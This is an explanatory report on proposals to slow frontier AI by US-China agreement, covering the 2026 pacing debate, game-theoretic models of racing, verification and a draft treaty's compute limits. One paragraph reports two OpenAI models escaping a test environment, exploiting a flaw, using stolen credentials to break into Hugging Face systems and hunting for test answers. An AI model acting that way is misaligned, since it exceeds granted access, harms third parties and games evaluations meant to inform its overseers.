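# Slowing frontier AI by international agreement: verification, open-weight developers and national security

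## What slowing frontier AI means, and who wants it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the work that produces their successors. A few companies do most of that work: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta in the United States, and a group of Chinese firms some way behind them. Researchers have argued for years that this work might one day have to go more slowly than competition would drive it. In 2026, company executives, more than a thousand of their employees and some politicians took up the argument. They call the idea pacing, which means deliberately controlling the speed of frontier development. This can involve slowing it, pausing it, or only keeping the option to do so.

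The leading developers are in the United States and China, which are rivals, so most plans for pacing depend on an agreement between the two countries. No such agreement exists as of early December 2026. The two governments have agreed to talk about AI risks and to warn each other of serious incidents, but neither has accepted a limit on how fast it may develop the technology.

### From chips to a released model

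Developers train frontier models in data centers where fast network links let tens of thousands of specialized chips work as one machine. The processing power these chips supply is called compute. A model is a very long list of numbers, its weights, which start out random. During training, the model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a stretch of text, and the training program adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct token more likely. The program repeats this over trillions of tokens.

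The usual measure of a training run is its total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. For a model that uses all its weights on every token, a common rule of thumb is C ≈ 6ND, where C is the compute in FLOP, N the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. Training a model with 100 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A chip with a peak rate of 10¹⁵ operations per second that reaches 40 percent of its peak in practice would need about 475 years, and 10,000 of them would need 17 days. Finishing such a run within weeks takes thousands of chips, which is why so many proposals for a slowdown start with chips and data centers.

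The training run produces a base model, which is good at continuing text but not yet very useful as a product. During post-training, the next stage, people write example answers for the model to imitate, raters or other AI models pick the better of two responses, and the developer rewards the model for solving tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics and code. Post-training can add considerable ability without a new run from scratch, which is a problem for limits based on the size of the run.

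Release is the last stage, but a developer can instead keep a model in-house and use it, for example to do the research that leads to the next model. Rules about release therefore don't cover a large part of development.

### Closed, open-weight and open-source models

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access, so it can refuse requests, watch for misuse and withdraw the model. The developer of an open-weight model cannot withdraw it after release, because anyone can download the weights and run them on their own hardware. Users can also train the model further, including in ways that remove the safety behavior the developer put in.

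Many people call open-weight models "open source", but strictly the term also requires releasing the code and enough information about the training data for a skilled outsider to build something equivalent. Someone with only the weights can use and alter the model, and the code and data information would also help them develop new models.

The central difficulty for any agreement is that a slowdown requires control over who can build and alter powerful models, and open release permanently gives up that control. Open release is also a significant practice, since the best open-weight models trail the closed ones by only months, and their defenders published their own letter in July. Each state also fears that its rival will take the lead if it holds back. A rival's open models would make that fear worse, because they would keep spreading regardless of what the restrained state did.

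### Four different requests

Public debate tends to run together four requests that would have very different effects.

The mildest proposal is to build the tools for a slowdown without using them yet. These would include ways to check what a rival is doing and rules about who decides when to slow down, and on what grounds. The employees behind the July statement "Pacing the Frontier" asked for this. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, said that many of the signers he had talked to "don't want a pause" but want to be able to slow down at some point, with a third party's support (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The Decoder also noted, in *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, that the statement calls for neither a stop nor a pause.

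Slowing now, which means continuing development at a lower rate starting today, is a bigger request. In a September 4 letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the signers asked all frontier laboratories to immediately set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework", which the laboratories would negotiate among themselves and third parties would verify. The signers reasoned that the technology would probably move faster than any government could, so the companies should act without waiting, but they did not regard this as a substitute for law. Later that month, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they were slowing their own companies' work, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026).

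A temporary pause stops work above some threshold for a fixed period or until some condition is met. The best-known call for one came in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a US nonprofit, published an open letter calling on all laboratories to stop, for at least six months, training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. No leading laboratory announced a pause in response.

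A ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at essentially all intellectual work, would prohibit a kind of system rather than limit the rate of progress. In October 2025 the same institute gathered signatures for a prohibition that would last until scientists broadly agree that such systems can be safe and controllable and the public strongly supports building them. Some researchers have drafted treaty text for a halt that might last decades. Under such a ban, less capable AI could remain in use and could in principle keep improving as long as it stayed short of superintelligence.

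Someone can support one of these without supporting the others. Signing "Pacing the Frontier" does not imply support for a pause, and the signers' caution does not mean they think the danger is remote.

### From the June texts to the July statement

The debate of 2026 took shape in June and centered on AI systems having begun to do much of the work of building AI systems. Anthropic published research arguing that its Claude models already wrote the large majority of the code going into its codebase, and that the world had no tools for pacing this acceleration if it kept compounding. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that political institutions were moving far more slowly than AI models, which could hardly produce a coherent line of code four years earlier.

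In *A blueprint for a federal framework*, OpenAI argued that governments need institutions able to evaluate frontier models and track how their capabilities change. Governments could tell only with that knowledge whether the risks call for more safeguards at home, international coordination or "other precautionary measures". The company said elected governments should make that decision, rather than private firms on their own. The paper does not ask for a slowdown, though its position allows for one.

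Meanwhile, the US government used export controls to make Anthropic suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks, and it forced OpenAI to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6, as Nolan recounts. These measures limited who could use finished models, but not how quickly the laboratories trained new ones.

The worry became concrete when OpenAI disclosed an accident in which two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research system, broke out of a closed test environment. The models found an unknown software flaw that let them reach the open internet, and used stolen credentials to enter the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. They were looking for the answers to the test they were taking. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing. OpenAI said the research system was an internal prototype it never meant to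 release, so no rule about public releases would have covered it.

"Pacing the Frontier" appeared on July 28 with support from two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, according to The Standard's *Tech employees call for US backed global effort to manage risks*. Its signers see a real risk that AI capabilities will speed up beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. Society may then need "the option to buy time" to deal with new risks, improve security and strengthen oversight, according to the passage in Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates*. But every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and no means of slowing everyone together exists. The signers therefore ask the US government to back international work on "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately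 pace" automated AI development, meaning AI research that AI systems carry out.

The request is addressed to one government, although the effort is meant to be international, and it does not require any company to slow down. Nolan calls its language careful and slightly vague, and attributes this to an unpredictable policy climate in Washington.

*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) preserves a copy of the signatory list from the first evening, with 1,134 signatories, 867 named and 267 anonymous. Anthropic employed 533 of them (nearly half), OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. The Google and Meta signers are a tiny share of workforces that run to tens of thousands. The signatories' seniority matters more than their number. Dario Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao. However, they signed as individuals, and a chief scientist's signature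 does not commit the company.

The day after the statement was published, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he had discussed the "need" to slow down, according to *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026). The count had passed 1,300 by August 4, when Gottheimer joined the statement's supporters in the US Congress (*Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*, 2026).

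### September: company slowdowns and a summit

In September, two executives moved from discussing tools to announcing restraint. Amodei announced a precautionary slowdown, while warning that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead and create a serious national security risk. Altman also scaled back OpenAI's development, and wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". ABC News reported both moves. They are the clearest sign that the executives meant what they had been saying, but they are promises the same executives can reverse, and the July statement had just explained why such promises are hard to keep.

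President Donald Trump was not persuaded. "Whoever wins with AI wins", Trump told reporters that month, playing down the need for a slowdown.

Trump received China's president, Xi Jinping, at a summit in Washington on September 24 and 25. The two countries had already held a first AI dialogue during trade talks in the United States, China's Commerce Ministry told reporters (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). The summit made this a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and added a communication channel for AI incidents. Some commentators compared the channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow.

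*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com Staff, 2026) compares the two published versions, which differ in small ways. The White House called the talks a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said the next exchange would occur "by November 2026", while the Chinese State Council called them an "AI Dialogue" and said the next exchange would occur "in November". "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general, so despite its American name, the dialogue has no special connection with the superintelligence that campaigners want to ban.

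Neither part limits development. Trump said at the time that he did not want new guardrails because they might make the United States lose its lead, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (ChinaTechNews.com Staff, 2026). *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) pointed out that it was also unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. Analysts interviewed for *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026) still saw some value in the outcome, because working groups can keep disputes from escalating.

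### What became of the November exchange

The Chinese side had a fairly concrete agenda for the talks. In October Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a commentary account of China's state broadcaster, reported in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* what people close to the talks expected. The two sides would first try to agree on what counts as a major risk or a severe loss of control. They would then settle which incidents a government must report, how soon, with what information, and what happens if it fails to. Such definitions and reporting duties would be useful groundwork for an agreement on pacing, but would fall far short of one.

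US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who led the American preparations, described a looser exchange in a speech on November 10. It would cover methods for testing advanced models and a direct line for alerts, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (ChinaTechNews.com Staff, 2026) noted that the plan contained no commitment to slow AI development. A week later, the public still did not know who would staff the alert channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

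It remains unconfirmed whether the dialogue then met as a separate session. On November 24, a photo caption in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article in the Chinese business outlet Caixin, still listed the next round as due that month. The most clearly recorded exchange in November was between the two presidents, who talked for an hour in Shenzhen on November 19 during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit.

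At that meeting, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, and that AI should not launch major military actions by itself, Bessent said afterwards in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to stay under human control, but does not mention a military understanding. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted that more than a week later, neither government had explained how the understanding would work. The understanding concerns the use of AI in war, so a state could comply fully and still develop new models as fast as it liked.

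The two governments were no closer to agreement on development itself. In Shenzhen, Trump spoke against global AI rules while Xi asked for coordination on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in data centers abroad. Bessent saw no contradiction in this, because he believed American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defense against dangerous Chinese models. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the Group of 20 summit in Miami.

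## When rival states would agree to slow down

Whether the United States and China will accept a limit on AI development depends on how dangerous each government thinks the technology is and on what it expects the other to do. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on other people's choices, helps to separate these two factors.

### A two-state example

Suppose that two states can each race or slow down, and that each would lose 100 in an AI catastrophe. The probability of a catastrophe is 20 percent if both race, 12 percent if only one races and 2 percent if both slow down. A state that races alone gains an advantage worth A, and the other loses A. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody knows the real ones. The table shows the average result for one of the states.

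| | The other state slows | The other state races |
|---|---|---|
| This state slows | −2 | −12 − A |
| This state races | −12 + A | −20 |

If the other state slows down, racing is better when −12 + A is greater than −2, that is, when A is above 10. If the other state races, slowing down is better when −12 − A is greater than −20, that is, when A is below 8.

When A is above 10, each state does better by racing whatever the other does. Both race and end up with −20, although both would have preferred −2. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and promises alone don't solve it, because each side gains by breaking them.

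When A is between 8 and 10, racing is the better choice only against a rival that also races. Game theorists call this an assurance game, a stag hunt or a trust dilemma, in which each state slows down if it trusts the other to do the same. The trust it needs grows with A. At A = 9, a state should slow down if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do so, but at A = 9.8 it has to be 90 percent sure.

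When A is below 8, slowing down is best whatever the other state does, and the two hardly need an agreement.

Critics of a slowdown usually assume a prisoner's dilemma. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, warned that stopping alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China" (quoted in Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*). Katzke and Futerman (2025) disagree in *The Manhattan Trap*, arguing that a race to superintelligence could start a war, produce a system nobody controls or upset a state's own politics. Both countries would therefore prefer that neither built it, which makes the situation a stag hunt. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also describes a stag hunt, provided that the leading nations come to understand the risks. In terms of the example, the two camps disagree about how large A is compared with the cost of a catastrophe,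 which game theory cannot settle.

A model in which each side chooses only once also leaves out that rivals can watch each other and change course. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that choose at every moment how fast to develop, from a full stop to top speed. Safety research advances at a fixed fraction g of top speed. Once the leading company's capability passes what safety research can handle, both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A company's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate β.

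The outcome depends on the hazard, roughly the rate at which disasters would occur if both companies raced. If the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), the companies cannot sustain a joint slowdown. If it is above (1 − g)α, a joint slowdown is stable and an unconditional race is not. Between the two cutoffs, either can last, even though companies that start level would both earn more by slowing down.

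Fudenberg and Koh work through a case in this middle range, with cutoffs of 0.5 and 1 and a hazard of 0.9. The leader earns more by holding back until its rival catches up than by racing at once, but only if the rival will then pace too. If the rival races regardless, holding back earns the leader 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, against 0.3448 for racing at once. The same companies facing the same risk can therefore race or pace, depending on what they expect of each other. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China. They count only lost profits as the harm from a disaster, so a government that also counts lost lives would have more reason to pace.

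### When cheating pays

An agreement can change a prisoner's dilemma by penalizing racing. Suppose a state that cheats loses L if the other side catches it in time and gains G otherwise. If the chance of timely detection is p, cheating gains the state (1 − p)G − pL on average. Complying is the better choice when this is negative, that is, when p is greater than G/(G + L).

With G = 10 and L = 5, the chance of detection has to exceed 10/15, or 67 percent. With L = 20, it only has to exceed 10/30, or 33 percent, so a heavier penalty can make up for weaker monitoring. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) proposes much the same standard. Wagman, a former head of Israel's authority against money laundering, accepts that perfect verification is impossible and wants cheating to be detectable enough, and the penalty heavy enough, that compliance is the rational choice.

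Detection has to be timely because the penalty depends on what the other side can still do. Usually the other side would resume its own development or impose sanctions. If the cheater already has a decisive lead, such as a system that can disable its rival's defenses, the rival has no effective response. L is then close to zero and the cheater keeps G, so late detection is no more useful than no detection.

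Fudenberg and Koh get a similar result in a model where companies can hide their progress for a fixed time. A company that secretly switches from pacing to top speed gains a lead of (1 − g) times the length of the delay, and it keeps that lead even if its rival then races too. At moderate levels of risk, companies keep pacing only if the delay is short enough.

The victim of cheating must also be willing to respond. NIPP (2026), a US think tank on defense policy, argues that Washington is usually "loath to call out and seriously act upon" violations because it wants to protect the arms control process. If a cheater expects a penalty of only 1 against a gain of 10, the chance of detection has to be above 91 percent to deter it. NIPP is skeptical of arms control in general, and AI may be an easier case because the obvious response to cheating would be to go back to full speed, which plenty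 of companies and officials would be happy to do. The danger might instead be that one side uses a doubtful violation as an excuse to leave.

### What rivals know about each other

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) found that rivals can be less safe when they know more about each other.

In their model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI then works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team that loses to a safe rival gets 1 − e, where e is enmity, so at e = 1 a rival's safe win is as bad for the team as a disaster.

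Suppose first that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Each wins with probability 1/n. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the cut also makes its AI more dangerous in the cases where it would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. The two effects balance at s = μ/(en), so the probability of a disaster is 1 − μ/(en), as long as μ is smaller than en.

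With two teams, full enmity and μ = 1.5, the risk is 25 percent if neither team knows any capabilities. With five teams it is 70 percent. Knowledge also raises the risk. For two teams, the formulas give 50 percent if each team knows only its own capability and 52 percent if each knows both. When capabilities are public, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity level, so a leader with a close rival takes almost no precautions. If enmity is only 0.5, private knowledge is riskier than public knowledge, at 33 percent compared with about 30 percent, but ignorance is still the safest.

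This result may not count against agreements that make states reveal their progress, because the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model set their precautions once and cannot respond to what a rival does later. The companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model can respond, and openness helps them pace because a cheater has to expect a quick reaction. Telling two rivals how close their race is could therefore be dangerous when they have no agreement, but the same information could sustain an agreement. Armstrong and colleagues also point out that secrecy can make it harder to build trust.

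### Inspections that reveal too much

States rarely agree to limit their weapons, even when monitoring could make cheating unattractive. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that the monitoring itself is the main obstacle. Inspectors must see enough to detect cheating (the transparency requirement), but not so much that their government would gain by attacking or by building weapons to exploit what they learned (the security requirement). A deal is possible only if some level of access meets both requirements.

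In Coe and Vaynman's model, a deal would always be possible without this conflict, however tempting it is to cheat, because a state could make itself transparent enough that cheating would be hopeless. The conflict gets worse when the restricted activity is small, quick or similar to civilian work, and when it takes place near other secrets.

Iraq is their starkest case. It had suspended its banned weapons programs by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, and the United States took the obstruction as a sign of guilt. The office that Iraq had put in charge of hiding those programs also protected Saddam Hussein, whom Washington was trying to overthrow. Inspectors who looked closely enough to confirm that the programs had ended would also have learned how to reach Saddam.

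In the 1920s and 1930s, the great powers limited their largest warships, which took years to build and were easy for spies to count. They failed to limit aircraft because civilian factories could quickly switch to military production and Britain feared that inspections would show how poorly it had prepared for war.

The 1987 treaty that eliminated intermediate-range missiles shows that negotiators can sometimes design inspections that verify compliance but limit what they reveal. The United States first proposed inspections anytime and anywhere, then concluded that it could not accept them on its own soil. The final treaty relied on more limited access and on a sensor at a missile factory that could identify a banned missile without exposing the details of permitted ones.

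AI looks more like aircraft than battleships because the same chips can serve customers, train a new model or do military work, and inspectors would want to examine things closely tied to a laboratory's weights and methods. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) noted that the Pentagon announced agreements in May 2026 to use eight technology companies' AI on its classified networks.

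AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) argues that inspections would add little security risk, because inspectors would learn little that a determined rival could not already get. Employees move between companies and publish research, and states can hack the laboratories or recruit insiders. The argument is plausible for training methods but less so for military work. If laboratories leak that badly, each state could also learn a good deal about the other's compliance by spying, and might need fewer inspectors.

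### The problem of second place

The two states in the first example start level, but American companies are actually ahead, so a freeze at current levels would affect the two countries unequally. Suppose the freeze leaves the state in second place worse off by F. Complying then gives it −2 − F, and racing alone becomes attractive once A is above 10 − F. At A = 9, that state would keep an agreement that affected both sides equally, but would break a freeze if F were above 1.

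The state that is behind may also think it could lose much more than income. Goldstein and Salib oppose the race in Lawfare but explain the reasoning behind it, which is that the state that comes second could be annihilated in a war against an opponent with unassailable, AI-powered military dominance. The user alesziegler argued on the Effective Altruism Forum that China might accept an equal ceiling on capabilities but probably not a permanently lower one. China was behind in nearly everything in 1990 and now leads in several fields, so its leaders have reason to think they can catch up. This is one person's reading of Beijing, but it is consistent with China's incentives.

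Under an equal ceiling, the leader has to wait while its rival catches up. Fudenberg and Koh's pacing works this way. The follower races until it draws level, the leader stops at some point to wait, and both pace from then on. The leader agrees to this only if safety research is not too far behind. Otherwise it does better by keeping its lead and accepting the danger.

Governments are unlikely to give up a lead readily. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, points out that states use arms control to gain an advantage as well as to disarm or stabilize their rivalry. A leader that accepted parity would also have no head start if the agreement collapsed. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, want the United States to extend its lead over China to buy time to manage risks and gain more leverage in negotiations.

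The leading state can also argue that keeping its lead is safer, since parity without a reliable agreement might be more dangerous than a clear lead. In Armstrong and colleagues' model with public information, the leader takes the fewest precautions when its rival is close behind. Roussel and colleagues likewise find that states are most tempted to race near parity. But a clear lead can also be unstable. In the case Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion", the leader is worried enough to pause, and its rival sees a chance to catch up and races.

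### Slowing down alone

Companies have tried one-sided restraint. In September 2023 Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, which tied the safeguards a model required to its capabilities. The company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

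Anthropic dropped this commitment on February 24, 2026. It explained that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). The company also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*.

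In the example, slowing down alone still helps a little, cutting the risk from 20 to 12 percent. Anthropic claimed that a lone pause might achieve less than that, or even make things worse. An outsider cannot easily tell this argument from a commercial excuse, since both lead to the same behavior. Either way, the episode shows that a promise is weak when the company that makes it can also rewrite it. Anthropic revised the policy three more times by the end of May.

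The slowdowns that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in September came within weeks of each other, roughly as an assurance game would predict. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote around that time that voluntary slowdowns should become commonplace until the industry has shared safety standards. He also wanted governments to make international coordination a top priority.

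Some authors think that the United States could slow down without an agreement with China. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that domestic limits would slow China too, because the American models that Chinese companies draw on would be less capable. *America First* assumes that only one country can produce a frontier model, in which case the United States might not need to coordinate with anyone. If they are right, slowing down alone can be worthwhile. But China's best models are only months behind, so it is doubtful that this would hold for a long American slowdown, even if it holds for a short one.

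### Where the models may mislead

Modeling the United States and China as two unified players hides disagreements within each country, such as the one between Trump and the American executives who want to slow down. Fudan University counts thousands of startups, academic laboratories and open-source communities that no pause could fully cover. The two-player simplification is still reasonable for the largest training runs, because few organizations have enough chips for them. Domestic politics does not always work against agreement. According to New Books Network's summary, Jane Vaynman's book *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) argues that uncertainty from leadership changes or social unrest can make arms control possible.

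The models also need a probability of catastrophe. Roussel and colleagues assume 15 percent for a race, based on surveys of AI researchers, and acknowledge that such surveys are very uncertain. The surveys measure opinions, and two governments could easily disagree about the probability. Suppose A is 7. A state that accepts the probabilities in the first example has cutoffs of 8 and 10, so it slows down whatever its rival does. A state that thinks all three probabilities are half as high has cutoffs of 4 and 5, so it races whatever its rival does. Agreeing on the evidence may therefore matter as much as building trust.

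The advantage a state would gain by winning the AI race is uncertain. It may be much smaller than governments fear if a rival can copy a breakthrough within months, or if better AI takes years to turn into military power. But a government that expects the winner to take everything will race even if that expectation is wrong.

Skeptics doubt that the danger justifies slowing down at all. When Anthropic raised the idea of a pause in June, the AI researcher Gary Marcus called its report a "bait and switch" because most of its evidence concerned faster programming under human supervision rather than AI that improves itself. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, argued that physical constraints limit self-improvement and that language models do not understand the physical world. Fudan University reports both objections. By August, Fist and colleagues were describing AI as regularly making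 breakthroughs in mathematics. These breakthroughs show that AI can do significant research without understanding the physical world, though they do not answer LeCun's point that it lacks this understanding.

*Should we pace AI self-improvement?*, by Fist and Khan, is one of the more careful assessments. Both work at the Institute for Progress, a US think tank that generally wants faster innovation. They find good evidence that AI systems are taking over AI research. The length of the software tasks that models can complete doubles about every seven months, and in a simple forecast, the evaluation group METR projects that AI will automate more than 99 percent of AI research tasks by 2032.

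They are less sure whether this will speed up progress. Anthropic's data suggested a steeper trend for its recent Mythos models, but an independent benchmark from the research group Epoch AI showed no speedup as of August. A shortage of chips or diminishing returns could keep progress at its current rate. Skills in areas where a program can check the answer, such as mathematics, might also not carry over to messier work. If progress stays gradual, governments have more time to respond to each risk as it appears, and a slowdown would delay new medicines and other benefits for little gain.

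Fist and Khan do worry about engineered viruses that spread before anyone can build defenses, models that escape control, and a company whose internal models are far ahead of anything the public can use. If slowing down becomes necessary, they would first define which automated research is too risky. Once a company crossed that threshold, the government would encourage it to move researchers and chips to safety work, defenses and practical applications. Those resources would still produce something useful, so less would be lost by slowing down.

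In their follow-up, Fist and colleagues say they are not certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh its downsides, particularly if governments regulate badly. They recommend preparations that would be worth making even if the risks turn out to be low. These include work on verification, because each country would have a strong incentive to break an agreement. By some optimistic counts, barely 50 people worldwide are working on verification technology.

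## What an agreement would limit, and when the limits would end

The fullest draft agreement comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US nonprofit best known for arguing that superintelligence built with current methods would cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out treaty articles for a halt that could last decades and explains each one. It presents its numbers as best guesses that negotiators would revise.

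### The draft treaty

The draft defines superintelligence as any AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can predict which training run would produce such a system, so the draft also bans activities that materially advance toward it.

The United States and China would form an Executive Council, which could later admit other states. It would decide by consensus, so either country could block a change to the rules. A Coalition Technical Body would track chips, review training runs and propose new limits. Its director-general could change a threshold immediately if waiting posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it.

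The main limits depend on how much compute a training run uses.

| Training run | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No report or approval |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban |
| Post-training above 10²³ FLOP | Ban |

These limits are well below current practice. A training run of 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, enough to train a model with 100 billion weights, would be six times the cap. As of mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. People could keep using those models, but the cap on post-training would prevent large improvements to them.

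For a run in the monitored range, the developer would have to show the technical body all its code and training data and use only methods from an approved list. Inspectors from both the United States and China would have to approve the run before it started. This would make cheating harder, but it would also let each government obstruct the other's industry. The technical body could exempt activities it considers safe, such as work on medical technology and self-driving cars, though either country could veto an exemption.

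The draft would also require each country, within 120 days, to move every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s (Nvidia AI chips) into declared facilities that inspectors can visit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. A cluster of that size would take about a week to complete a run of 10²² FLOP and about two years to complete one of 10²⁴, so an illegal run on undeclared chips would be impractically slow.

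Finally, the draft restricts research that would make general-purpose models more capable or undermine the monitoring. Scher and colleagues say restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they think this agreement would fail without these limits.

Scher and colleagues admit that governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement, so they suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures and adding the limits in stages. But the draft agreement mostly controls training, because it assumes that no dangerous model exists yet. Once a model can do a substantial part of AI development, they write, governments would also have to control how people run it, which requires more intrusive monitoring. Anthropic's models already wrote most of the company's code by June 2026, so models may be close to that point or already past it.

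Scher and colleagues concede several other drawbacks. The world would forgo useful AI, the United States would give up its technological lead, inspections could leak secrets, and companies and financial markets would lose money. A government could also abuse its power to track researchers and centralize chips. They answer that without an agreement, between one and ten people might end up controlling superintelligence. That argument is convincing only if someone is likely to build a superintelligence that people can control, whereas governments would have the new surveillance powers from the start.

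### Why compute thresholds wear out

Scher and colleagues cite the 1974 treaty that capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons as a precedent for a numerical limit. But unlike the destructive power of a 150-kiloton explosion, which is fixed, the capability developers can get from 10²⁴ FLOP rises every year because they find better training methods and data.

If efficiency improves by a factor g each year, a result that needs C₀ FLOP today will need C₀/gᵗ after t years. The compute needed falls below a cap K after ln(C₀/K)/ln(g) years. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) estimates that g is about 6. Scher and colleagues use an older estimate of 3. The table applies both estimates to a result that needs 10²⁵ FLOP today and adds a slower rate for comparison.

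| Yearly efficiency gain | FLOP needed after 1 year | FLOP needed after 3 years | Time until it fits under a 10²⁴ cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6× | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²² | 15 months |
| 3× | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 3.7 × 10²³ | 25 months |
| 1.5× | 6.7 × 10²⁴ | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 5.7 years |

The limit on undeclared chips also becomes less effective over time. Sixteen H100s would need about 19 years to complete a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP. If training efficiency improved sixfold each year, after three years the same chips could get the same result in less than five weeks.

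The Council could keep lowering the limits, but at the sixfold rate it would have to reduce the largest undeclared cluster from 16 chips to fewer than three after one year and to less than one after two. Even at the threefold rate, Scher and colleagues expect that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and they doubt that anyone could or should monitor them. Both countries would also have to approve each reduction, including whichever one had more to gain from the old limit.

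In December, Anthropic gave new evidence that compute is an imperfect guide to capability. Co-founder Sam McCandlish said in IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. He attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms. Anthropic had earlier accepted 10²⁶ FLOP as a starting point for regulation in California, but since June it has recommended 10²⁵. It expects the lower threshold to affect its own models more than most competitors' because it believes its training is more efficient.

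At sixfold gains, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would fit under the draft's cap in about 31 months. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, called the disclosure really bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring compute. A commenter pointed out that Anthropic's strongest models could have used more, since the claim covered only "most" models.

Compute is still worth limiting. McCandlish stressed that it remains an important foundation of AI research and development, according to IT之家. Developers use chips for the many experiments that lead to a new method as well as for the final training run. Limiting the total compute a company uses for research might therefore remain effective longer than limiting the size of one run.

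### How much research limits would help

A ban on research would have to eliminate more than three quarters of the progress, measured on a logarithmic scale, to slow the yearly gain from sixfold to 1.5-fold. In the example above, the cap would then last almost six years instead of 15 months.

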